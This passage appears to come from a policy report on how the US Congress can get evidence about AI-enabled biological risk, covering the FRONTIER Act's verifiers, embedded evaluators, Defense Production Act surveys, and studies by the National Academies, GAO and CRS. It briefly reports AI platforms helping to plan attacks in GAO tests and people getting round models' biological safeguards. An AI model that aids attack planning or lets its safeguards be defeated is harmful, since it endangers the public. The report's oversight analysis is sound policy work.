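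amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary critical of the bill, sets out the main tiers. A large developer must publish a framework that says how it will handle catastrophic risk, including how it decides to release a model, and have an independent auditor check each year that it is following the framework. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" for continuing assessment. The verifier's question is harder than the auditor's. It must judge whether the framework would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low even if the company followed it perfectly.

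Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel biological weapons between April and June 2026. An auditor could confirm that the company had applied the new wording correctly, while a verifier would have to judge whether the wording itself was good enough.

A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. Fathom (2026) argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a law, and that the threat of losing a licence will keep them honest. Fathom is a nonprofit that developed this model, so it has an interest in its success, but it also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said outside audits alone are not enough.

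The size thresholds are the bill's most serious weakness for biology. They would cover the companies behind the best-known chatbots, but universities and small companies that train biological design models fall below the $5 billion revenue threshold. The bill's strictest checks would therefore miss their models, which Pannu wants CAISI to examine.

Congress would also receive less than the bill's title suggests. Members could read the published frameworks and model cards, as anyone could. The Government Accountability Office would review the capacity, independence and barriers to entry of the market for assessors every year. That would help Congress judge the quality of the assessors, but would not assess biological risk. An amendment requiring verifiers to send a short biological summary to the relevant committees would fix this at little cost.

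A simpler House bill, introduced on 25 June, would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Reporting would be quicker to set up than a licensed profession of verifiers, but the government would have to trust companies to recognise and disclose those capabilities.

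#### Evaluators inside the company

An assessor who works inside a company can read internal messages, attend meetings and notice when staff are worried, while one who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for independent evaluators to work inside frontier laboratories. The FRONTIER Act moves towards this by requiring continuing assessment, although a verifier could meet that requirement without placing anyone inside the company.

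Companies have started to try giving outside evaluators access voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, and kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

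Embedded evaluators could be the best available source on questions such as how often people get round a model's biological safeguards. But METR and its counterparts are not accountable to Congress, and they keep their access only as long as the company allows it. A law could make their access permanent and require them to notify CAISI of a serious biological finding within, say, a week. It should also limit how long one evaluator can stay at one company, because evaluators who work with the same engineers every day may come to share their views.

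### A survey that companies have to answer

The government may be able to learn a great deal about a model without accessing it. Developers already run extensive biological tests, and an official could require them to hand over the results. The president has a power suited to this, which long predates chatbots.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president, or an agency acting for the president, survey private companies for information relevant to national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the surveys. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose surveying biological manufacturers to find out what laboratory and production capacity the country could use in an outbreak, and they explain the method in detail. The same steps would work for a survey of AI developers' CBRN capabilities and safeguards.

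1. An agency asks for the survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base* lists the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security among its usual customers. The health department could be the one to ask about biology, perhaps jointly with Homeland Security.
2. The bureau settles the scope. A survey must concern the ability of American industry to support national defence. It must also be well defined and must not duplicate information the government already has.
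3. The bureau and the requesting agency choose who will receive it. They can pick anyone likely to have relevant information, whatever their size or place in the supply chain. They could therefore include small makers of biological AI models as well as the frontier companies.
4. They write the questions. Past surveys have covered research, customers, finances and business strategy. An AI survey could ask which models a company had tested for biological risk, what it found, which safeguards it used and how often people had defeated them.
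5. The companies must answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells recipients that the law requires a response, and a company that refuses risks civil and criminal penalties.
6. The bureau combines the answers into an assessment for the agency that asked.

In the last step, the assessment goes to the executive, so Congress might not see it. Congress would need a separate provision requiring the bureau to send it a summary, with a classified annex for anything dangerous. It could include that provision in a law ordering the survey, so that the duties to collect and share the information took effect together.

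#### The earlier attempt

Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. The reports had to cover how developers trained and secured the models, who owned the weights, and how the models performed in red-team exercises, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that section 705 of the Act was probably the main legal basis.

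The Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey in 2024 and in September proposed a rule to make the reports regular. The bureau said it needed the rule because the government must know whether industry is ready to supply national defence (Federal Register, 2024). In its announcement, it linked the plan to its long history of surveying defence industries. LawAI judged from the public comments that a court challenge was unlikely and expected the reporting duty to last unless the next administration dropped it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the rule.

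Section 705 was unaffected, but the episode shows how fragile an information power is when only the president decides whether to use it. The Defense Production Act also expires unless Congress renews it, and the last extension that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues record ran to 30 September 2026. Congress has reauthorised the Act more than fifty times but has let it lapse at least twice in the past forty years, so anyone planning a survey first has to check that the power is in force.

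A survey also has limits that testing does not. It collects only what companies already know, so a company that never tested its model for biology would have nothing to report. Companies also use different tests, so officials would struggle to compare their answers. But a survey would be the fastest way to find out what each company has tested, and CAISI could use the answers to decide where to test first.

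#### Reporting incidents as they happen

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also recommend permanently requiring AI developers, cloud computing providers and some research institutions to tell a federal body about dangerous capabilities, stolen access, malicious biological misuse and failed safeguards. That body would keep a secure database of these incidents and send Congress reports on the lessons, with the names removed. A committee would learn less from these reports than from company-by-company results, but they could circulate widely without exposing anyone's secrets.

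| Arrangement | Who examines the evidence | Can a developer refuse? | What Congress would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's current agreements | CAISI | Yes | Whatever CAISI or the developer chooses to share |
| 2024 Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | A new Commerce Department office | No | The results go to the office, so Congress would have to ask for them |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | No | A recommendation for permanent oversight, based on the tests |
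| Pannu's proposal | CAISI | Congress would have to decide | No report, unless Congress adds one |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | No, if it is very large | Published company frameworks and a yearly review of the assessor market |
| Section 705 survey | Commerce Department | No | Nothing automatic; a law could require a summary |
| Incident reporting | A designated federal body | No | Anonymised reports on lessons learned |

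### The case against compulsion

Companies worry most about trade secrets. A full set of test results could show a competitor how a model was trained and where it is weak, and a copy of the unprotected model would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service. The risk of theft is serious, but officials can reduce it by testing the model on the developer's own computers, so that no copy leaves the developer's premises. Companies answering a section 705 survey can also ask the government to keep their answers confidential. Congress rarely needs the trade secrets themselves, and a developer that publishes a system card has already released much of what Congress does need.

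Cost is a weaker objection. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Each year's funding would be about fifty times the cost of the Active Site laboratory trial. CAISI has many other jobs, but with that budget it could afford a serious biological programme. Finding people will be harder. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to let the testing body hire faster and negotiate salaries individually. That would help, though few public salaries can match an AI company's.

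Developers also fear delay. Thirty days is not long compared with the months a company spends building a model, but a queue could make the wait much longer. amuse on X imagines a market with three approved assessors and a nine-month wait for an appointment, which would make the rule work like a ban for any company short of money. A fixed deadline would prevent this by letting the company release the model after 30 days while any unfinished testing continues. However, testers cannot complete a laboratory trial of uplift in a month, so Congress would be giving up the chance to see those results before release.

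Capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, is harder to prevent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI would develop its test methods with the companies it measures. The paper adds that there is still no agreed way to evaluate CBRN capability and that the framework never defines "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would hire its own verifier, which would similarly tempt the verifier to be lenient. The bill has rules on conflicts of interest, and the Commerce Department could revoke a licence.

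Government testers need help from developers, who know their models best. Congress could limit the influence this gives developers by having scientists outside the industry set the biological questions and by asking a national laboratory to repeat some of CAISI's tests. A committee could then ask about any differences between the two sets of results.

One objection to testing and surveying American companies is that they would lose customers while Chinese companies carried on as before. War on the Rocks warns that sudden restrictions on American models could push users towards Chinese alternatives that are cheaper and nearly as good. That is a strong argument against unpredictable bans, but a test with a published deadline is predictable, and a survey would not delay a release at all. American law cannot easily compel a company in China to answer questions, but officials can download and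 test the many Chinese models whose weights are public. A testing programme that ignored those models would give Congress a badly incomplete picture.

Opponents can also argue that no new law is needed because the executive already has the necessary powers. Lawfare considered whether the president could order developers to submit models for vetting. It named the Defense Production Act, an emergency economic powers law and the Communications Act as possible grounds, but dismissed the last two fairly easily. It thought the question would be hard to settle until the administration explained its reading of the law. The case for relying on existing powers is stronger for a survey, since the bureau has run many. But the current administration has chosen voluntary testing, and the 2023 reporting duties ended with a change of president, so Congress cannot count on getting evidence if the White House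 decides whether to collect it.

If Congress could pass only one new measure soon, the best choice would be a compulsory survey with a summary for its committees. The survey would use an existing office and cover the makers of biological models as well as chatbots, without affecting release dates. Testing would still be needed to check what the companies report. Congress should then pass a law that makes CAISI permanent and gives it a right of access to models, and the survey would help Congress write that law.

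### Where the bills stand

By August 2026 Congress had not passed any law imposing safety requirements on AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved eleven bills in July that contain most of the Great American AI Act. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The committee oversees federal technology programmes, so the bills probably include the provisions on CAISI.

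The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee instead. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces could be combined into one bill for a possible floor vote in December. The package would also override some state AI laws for three years, a politically difficult provision. Even if the House passes the bill in December, the Senate will have only a few weeks to act before unfinished bills lapse in early January.

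The next Congress may move faster. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate homeland security committee, has promised that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks to homeland security (MeriTalk, *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, 2026). She could use the hearing to ask CAISI's director how many of the frontier models released in 2026 the centre has tested for biological risk.

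## Studies by independent bodies

Officials who run a testing programme can tell a committee how many models they have tested, but they are badly placed to judge the quality of those tests. Congress can ask for a judgement from outside the agency, usually from the National Academies, a commission created by law, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Congressional Research Service, or a research centre that an agency funds but does not run. These bodies differ in who can request a study, who pays for it, how long it takes and what information they can demand. None of them has a general right to see an AI company's private test results.

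### The National Academies on biological models

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private nonprofit institutions that advise the government under an 1863 federal charter. For each study they recruit a committee of outside experts, mostly academics, who serve without pay. Congress can get a study by passing a law that requires an agency to commission one.

The best-known independent study of AI and biology is the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). President Biden, rather than Congress, ordered it in the October 2023 executive order that also led to the Homeland Security report, and the Pentagon paid for it. According to the National Academies, the committee had to assess how AI could increase or reduce biosecurity risks, and consider the security implications of training AI on biological data that the government owns or funds.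 It was to concentrate on diseases that spread from person to person and could cause an epidemic or pandemic.

Pentagon and White House officials met the committee in June 2024 and asked for a balanced account of benefits and risks. The committee held three public meetings between August and October and published its report on 14 March 2025, more than 16 months after Biden's order. President Trump had revoked the order by then.

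#### What the committee found

The committee examined what biological AI models add to the existing danger. It reviewed published research and heard from experts but ran no experiments. Biological engineers work in a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the results. The committee concluded that AI helps most with generating ideas and designing, and can also help people learn from their data. AI does not necessarily make building and testing easier, though automated laboratories might change that.

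The committee then looked at three possible misuses, from the simplest to the most complex.

| Possible misuse | Conclusion in March 2025 | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins and other simple molecules | Available tools can do this | Probably local |
| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Tools may predict some very specific traits, but data are thin and the biology is complex | Could be an epidemic or pandemic if the tools improve |
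| Designing a new virus from scratch | No available tool can do this, and no known dataset could train one | Potentially the greatest of the three |

A shortage of data explains much of this. A developer needs a large, good dataset to train a capable biological model, so a new dataset can give early warning of a new ability. The committee's main recommendation was therefore that the Pentagon and CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, adopt an "if-then" strategy. If researchers assemble a worrying kind of dataset, the government starts checking whether models have gained the related ability. If one has, the government assesses the danger and acts to reduce it.

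The National Academies' if-then strategy is more useful to a legislature than a list of what models could do in 2025, because a committee could ask every six months which of the "if" conditions had been met. But the National Academies can only make recommendations, so no agency had to adopt the strategy.

The committee's finding that no AI tool could design a new virus soon needed qualifying. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the designs worked. Those viruses cannot infect people, and designing a human virus is much harder, so the pandemic threat that worried the committee had not arrived. But a legislator who repeated the finding in late 2025 would have been relying on outdated information.

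#### What the committee left out

The National Academies' study did not cover general-purpose chatbots, except to consider how people might one day use them to operate biological tools. The committee saw no classified information and did not intend its report as a threat assessment. A legislator worried about a partly trained group using a chatbot would therefore find little in it.

The same year, two RAND researchers studied the general-purpose models that the Academies had not covered. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that current models make biological weapons a greater risk. They thought better benchmarks could help developers make future models safer, but that avoiding a catastrophe might take broader measures. Their conclusion is compatible with the Academies' because the two studies examined different models,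 but a member of Congress who had heard only one of them could easily have come away too relaxed or too alarmed.

The division between chatbots and biological tools makes less sense now than it did in 2024, because Mythos 5 has since beaten a specialised protein model on one test. A follow-up study should therefore cover both types of system.

The National Academies briefed Congress on the committee's work in three online sessions, open only to members and their staff. The first was on 13 March 2025, the day before the report was published, and the others were in April and May. Spreading the sessions over two months let staff who had missed the first one, or had since read the report, bring questions to a later one.

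### Two commissions with similar names

Congress can also create a temporary commission to study a subject and make recommendations. It established the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in section 1091 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2022. The commission belongs to the legislative branch, so it does not answer to the agencies it advises. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), four of the commission's 12 members are sitting legislators: Representatives Bice and Khanna and Senators Young and Padilla. These members can introduce its recommendations as legislation. The commission issued its final report on 8 April 2025, and by 17 April members of both houses had introduced a bill to create the national biotechnology office it had recommended.

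The commission spent more than three years on its mandate to consider what the United States needed to "advance and secure" biotechnology, and it wrote mostly about competition with China. It warned that the United States was falling behind, made 49 recommendations to Congress and called for at least $15 billion over five years. It treated the meeting of AI and biology largely as a contest that the country had to win. It also wanted better tools to prevent accidents and misuse, among many other proposals.

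The commission's staff had earlier addressed biological risk more directly in a short discussion paper, NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio*. They predicted that biological design tools would soon have a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT's. They suggested that intelligence agencies assess emerging threats from AI and biology every year, along with possible countermeasures. Outside scientists would help write these assessments, which would be unclassified with an optional classified annex. The staff expected the work to force the agencies to hire more people trained in both fields.

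The staff also suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology oversee an independent group of experts to assess the risks of particular models, quickly enough to avoid delaying innovation. That would have given Congress something close to a standing second opinion. The staff described these as ideas under consideration and received outside advice on them. *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) provided comments on behalf of four research and policy organisations a year before the final report. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the final recommendations mentions neither the yearly assessment nor the independent group.

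The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense sounds like a similar body but is private. It is based at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, chooses its own subjects, and can work much faster. It held a public meeting on AI and biological threats on 4 June 2026 and published *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* in July, which made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its plan for defending against biological threats. The commissioners judged that large language models can now give "meaningful technical guidance" throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. They called for investment in model testing and safeguards, disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments, and DNA screening.

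That judgement covers the chatbots that the National Academies left out and takes account of newer models. But the commissioners could not require anyone to give evidence, and no agency has to respond to their recommendations. Staff who read that "the biodefense commission" has found something should check which kind of commission it is.

Other private groups produce studies that Congress can use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 roundtable of academic, industry and government experts. It came out in January 2026, so even a private group with no official procedures to follow can take seven months to publish a summary of a meeting.

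### What an auditor can demand

GAO, which works for Congress, has much stronger rights of access than the other independent bodies. Its head, the Comptroller General, may inspect agency records and sue for them. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* sets out the procedure for both.

1. If an agency has not produced a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General can send its head a written request. The head has 20 days to reply and must describe anything withheld and give the reason.
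2. If GAO still cannot see the record, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the president, the attorney general, the White House budget director, the agency and Congress.
3. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General can sue in the federal court in Washington. A judge who orders the agency to hand over the record can punish disobedience as contempt.

GAO could therefore go to court about 40 days after a formal request. Officials know this, so GAO rarely needs to sue.

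GAO cannot sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, which would cover much of what the government knows about hostile groups. The president or the budget director can also block a suit over certain internal deliberations and law enforcement records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work.

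GAO can subpoena a private company's records only if a law or the company's own agreement already gives GAO access, so it normally could not obtain a developer's unpublished test results. But if the developer had given them to CAISI, GAO could probably inspect CAISI's copy and would have to keep the information as confidential as CAISI does.

#### Getting a place in the queue

GAO pays for its studies from its own budget, so it has to choose among requests. Its 2017 protocols give first priority to work that Congress mandates, then to requests from party and committee leaders, and then to requests from individual members. Mandates include instructions in committee reports, so an instruction of this kind is enough to give a study top priority.

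GAO normally tells a member within ten working days whether it will accept a request. It briefs the member regularly on progress and also on preliminary results, so a committee can learn about the findings before the final report. Agencies have up to 30 days to comment on a draft, and GAO publishes the substance of their comments with its own response. The member who requested the study can then delay its public release for up to 30 more days, but GAO releases mandated reports immediately.

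#### An audit of risky pathogen research

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) is a good test of what these powers produce. Five Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee wanted to know what had resulted from "gain-of-function research of concern", experiments that change a microbe in ways that could make it more dangerous to people. GAO also examined how the Department of Health and Human Services decides whether such work is safe enough to fund. The audit ran from January 2024 to January 2026, and the report became public 30 days after GAO issued it.

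The auditors read internal guidance and review forms and interviewed officials at four of the department's agencies. They found the procedures for reviewing risk consistent with federal biosafety guidance. They also obtained figures the department had not published. Officials at the National Institutes of Health, for example, said their agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents covered by the federal policy on research that could be misused. The Food and Drug Administration had not refused any pathogen project because of its risks.

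GAO found that the department already gave other parts of the government much of the information it kept from the public, including the results of risk reviews and the precautions researchers took. When auditors asked why, Food and Drug Administration officials said that nobody required them to publish it. Officials at two other agencies favoured sharing more. GAO recommended that the department publish the main results of its reviews and update them regularly. The department neither agreed nor disagreed.

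GAO cannot force an agency to follow its advice. Its 2023 recommendations to the same department on research with potential pandemic pathogens were still open in December 2025. But agencies had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations GAO made over the previous decade on the safety and security of pathogen research.

The auditors had much less success with the scientific question of whether the research had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. They reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts, four of whom said it had and four of whom said it had not. GAO reported the disagreement without resolving it. It would probably do the same if Congress asked whether AI makes a biological attack more likely, because auditors are good at establishing what an agency did but have no special way to settle a dispute among virologists.

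GAO's access to information abroad is also limited. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a 25-month GAO study, compared American laboratory safety guidance with that of ten other members of the G20 group of large economies. It used publicly available documents and did not check whether any government enforced its rules. China's guidance included most of the extra precautions that the United States recommends for high-risk agents, but Congress could not tell from the study whether Chinese laboratories take them.

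#### Audits of AI

A GAO audit of how the government assesses AI-enabled biological risk is hard to find. The closest publication from GAO's technology assessors is *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), a short introduction for legislators. It lists advice on building weapons among the harmful things AI systems can produce and warns that no system is fully secure, but it does not discuss biology.

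In March 2026 Representative Pfluger, the sponsor of H.R. 1736, asked GAO for a fuller study of AI and terrorism (Pfluger 2026). He asked how AI has changed what extremists can do, how it has changed the work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and how those agencies work with technology companies. None of the questions mentions biological weapons, so GAO could answer all three thoroughly without discussing them. GAO accepted the request but could not start until staff finished other work, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe*. Soon after starting work, GAO normally meets with the requester's staff to discuss the questions, which would be a good time to add biology.

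By late 2026 GAO had also run some tests in which four AI platforms helped to plan attacks. Such tests can reveal weak safeguards but do not measure uplift.

### Fast advice from public sources

The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, works only for Congress. It answers questions from members and committees and explains policy choices without recommending one. Its main advantage is speed. It published its summary of the biotechnology commission's final report, with options for Congress, nine days after the report came out.

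The Congressional Research Service's brief on AI and biosecurity shows the value and limits of advice written from public sources. In the first version, dated 16 July 2026, the service said it could not determine whether the White House had replaced two overdue biosecurity policies, though any informed official could have told it. A committee can authorise the service to request an agency's records, but the service cannot sue for them as GAO can.

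The Congressional Research Service updated the brief on 16 November, 11 days after the White House released its DNA screening policy. The new version explained what that policy and the July research policy covered, including their limited application to AI developers. A member preparing for a hearing could read it in a few minutes and avoid asking about rules that no longer applied.

The analysts also changed their evidence between July and November. The July version quoted the chemist Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel laureate, who had said in June that she was not seeing chatbots come up with "a brand-new idea". The November version left out her remark, added Anthropic's report of people getting round its biological safeguards and mentioned uplift for the first time. It also changed a statement that AI "could be used" with biological tools to design drugs to say that it "is being used". These changes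 suggest greater concern, but the analysts did not explain them or judge how large the risk had become.

Both versions of the brief explain the rules and what members could do next. On the danger itself, they say only that AI-generated designs may not work, which is about as much as a careful analyst can say without test results or intelligence. Members therefore cannot learn from the brief whether the newest model has made the problem urgent.

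### Research centres that agencies pay for

Universities, companies and nonprofits run federally funded research and development centres, which federal agencies support under long-term agreements. Los Alamos National Laboratory is one such centre, and RAND manages several for the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Federal contracting rules allow these centres to see sensitive government data and confidential company data that an ordinary contractor would not get. Many of their staff have security clearances.

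These centres can also run experiments. The small Los Alamos trial of novices using ChatGPT needed a laboratory, biologists and permission to study the laboratory's own employees. A National Academies committee or a GAO audit team would have had to find all three elsewhere. Congress can get this kind of work by requiring an agency to hire a centre and send the results to congressional committees.

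However, a centre depends on its sponsoring agency for money and future work, and the agency usually decides what it studies. Los Alamos could credibly check the biological tests that CAISI runs, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. It would be a poor judge of the testing programme that S. 2938 would create in the Energy Department, because that department provides most of the laboratory's funding. A law can reduce this problem by naming a centre with a different sponsor and requiring it to send its findings to Congress and the agency at the same time.

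### The office that Congress closed

Congress once had its own body for such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972 to explain the likely effects of new technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. The office employed scientists and brought in outside experts for each study. In 1993 it published *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which assessed biological, nuclear and chemical weapons.

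A new Republican majority cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 as part of a drive to shrink Congress's own budget. Critics had complained that the office's studies took too long to help with votes and duplicated work that other bodies could do. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

GAO has since built a science and technology assessment team, which led its comparison of laboratory rules. The team covers some of the old office's ground, but it shares GAO's queue of requests and its auditing culture. A revived office could keep a few biologists and AI specialists working on this subject continuously, so that each study would not have to start by recruiting a committee. It would still have no right to developers' data unless Congress granted one, and it would compete with CAISI and the companies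 for the same scarce specialists. Adding those specialists to GAO would be cheaper and quicker, and GAO already has the power to inspect agency records.

### Depth against speed

| Body | Who can ask | Who pays | Time taken in a recent case | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | An agency or the president; Congress by law | Usually an agency | More than 16 months from order to report | Nothing |
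| Commission created by law | Congress | Congress | More than three years from law to final report | Depends on its law |
| GAO | Either house, a committee or a member | GAO's own budget | Two years | Most agency records; few company records |
| Congressional Research Service | A member or committee | Congress | Nine days to summarise a report | Nothing on its own authority |
| Federally funded research centre | The sponsoring agency; Congress by law | An agency | Varies | Depends on what the sponsor shares |

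An independent study is worth waiting for when an agency would otherwise be assessing its own work. GAO obtained figures that the health department had not volunteered, and Homeland Security could hardly have been frank about its own weaknesses in its 2024 report. Independent bodies also publish their methods and sources more often than agencies do, so critics can check their findings.

An independent body may still rely on an agency for facts. The National Academies committee was free to reach its own conclusions about biological models, but it could assess only what scientists and companies had made public. The sponsor's choice of question can matter just as much, and in this study the question excluded chatbots.

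Long delays harm some studies more than others. If GAO had spent the two years from January 2024 measuring what chatbots knew about virology, its results would have been out of date by publication, because models went from trailing experts to beating them during that time. An audit of CAISI's testing would stay useful much longer. It could examine whether CAISI tests each new model on biology, who grades the answers and who receives the results. Such an audit would also suit GAO, which has the skills to do it and the right to see agency records.

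A committee could order that audit now through its report on a spending bill and ask for a briefing on the preliminary results within six months. The auditors could not judge whether the tests were scientifically sound, so the committee should ask the National Academies to study that question and to include chatbots this time. The law commissioning the study should give the study panel access to CAISI's test designs and results.

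## Hearings, letters, funding conditions and subpoenas

Agencies often answer Congress late, and sometimes not at all. A committee can respond with letters, public hearings, conditions on an agency's funding and, finally, subpoenas. The stronger measures usually need more votes and can take years to produce anything.

### Late and missing answers

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. It gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 90 days to revise or replace the federal rules on screening DNA orders, and 120 days to do the same for the policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous.

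OSTP missed both deadlines. The research policy was due on 2 September 2025, but the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the administration released it on 28 July, nearly 11 months late. The DNA screening policy was due on 3 August 2025 and came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

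The president set these deadlines for his own staff, and they were for policies, not reports to Congress, so OSTP owed legislators nothing when the dates passed. But the order had already countermanded the earlier screening requirements, which left the future of screening uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Legislators therefore had good reason to want to know what would replace those requirements. In mid-July 2026, more than ten months after both deadlines, the Congressional Research Service still could not tell whether OSTP had met them.

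The order's third deadline has had less attention. OSTP had 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop and implement a strategy for risky research done without federal money, including DNA screening, according to the text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025). The Congressional Research Service covered the other two policies in its November 2026 brief but did not mention this strategy. The gap the strategy was supposed to fill is still open. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, calls on Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded science.

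The executive branch sometimes misses even deadlines that Congress sets by law. In February 2024, OSTP published a required inventory of research agencies' sexual harassment policies 15 months after the statutory deadline. According to a GAO summary reposted by Economic Populist, this delay held up later steps.

Agencies sometimes fail to act even when a law requires it. In December 2024 Congress required the Director of National Intelligence and the defence secretary to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. A year later they had not done so, and the intelligence agencies had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries", according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. The House and Senate intelligence committees accepted that other work in the executive branch might serve the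 same purpose. They gave the two officials 30 days from the new act's passage to create the group and 60 days to brief the committees on it, with no penalty for failing to comply.

#### How common lateness is

Nobody has a government-wide figure for late reporting to Congress, but auditors have examined some departments. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) found that the State Department reported 311 international commitments to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, nearly a third of them late. The late ones missed an average of 2.3 monthly reporting cycles. The department did not track which of its offices or which other agencies sent it information late. H.R. 7058 would make the department responsible for yearly reports on AI misuse.

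Some of the delay at the Pentagon is clerical. The number of new reporting requirements rose from 513 in fiscal 2000 to 1,429 in fiscal 2020, according to GAO's *Defense Management* (2022). Officials told the auditors that the legislative affairs office could take three to six months to find each requirement in the new laws and assign it. If Congress allowed 180 days for a report on AI and biology, half that time or more could pass before the right office was officially assigned the work. Many offices read the bills themselves to get an early start. But they also disputed some of their assignments, and one office contested between a quarter and a half of those it received. Officials blamed the disputes partly on ambiguous wording in the laws.

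GAO also found that the Pentagon did not consistently track whether reports were on time. About two-thirds of its active reporting requirements had no fixed due date because their timing depended on another event. The department was already planning improvements, including using spreadsheets in which the armed services committees name the responsible office. A committee ordering a biological assessment could also name the responsible office, then call a week later to check that the office knows about the assignment. This would prevent some delays that look to Congress like defiance.

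Agencies can delay independent studies too. The Pentagon took about 23 per cent longer to comment on draft audits in late 2024 than in late 2022, and GAO issued some reports to Congress late as a result (GAO, 2025).

The Government Publishing Office says it had more than 1,000 congressionally mandated reports from 90 agencies online by about April 2026. This makes submitted reports easier for the public to find, but someone in Congress still has to notice when one is missing.

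### Letters

A letter is the easiest remedy. Any member can send one without a vote, and staff can draft it in a day. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to the defence secretary about the AI Futures Steering Committee, which section 1535 of the 2026 defence act required the Pentagon to set up. He asked for a staff-level briefing within 60 days. In the full text, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he suggested six subjects for the committee, all to do with competition with China, and did not mention biology. The subjects included how well the United States could predict the abilities of Chinese models before their release and whether it could detect secret data centres.

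The 60 days ended in early May. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues could still find no public evidence that the steering committee existed. Pentagon officials may have briefed Banks's staff privately, but the public cannot tell whether the letter worked.

Banks tried again on 13 May, this time in a letter to five senior officials about the security risks of advanced AI. He praised their work and again requested a staff briefing within 60 days (Banks, 2026; reproduced in Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026). One recipient was Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, whose office was by then eight months late with one biosecurity policy and nine months late with the other. A friendly letter from the president's own party may well be received better than a hostile one.

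Unlike these letters, some requests create a legal duty to answer. A 1928 law requires an agency to provide information within the committee's jurisdiction if seven members of the House oversight committee or five members of the Senate homeland security committee ask for it. Members of the minority party can use this law without the chair's permission. However, the courts have not settled whether members can sue an agency that refuses, so in practice the law mainly gives a letter more weight.

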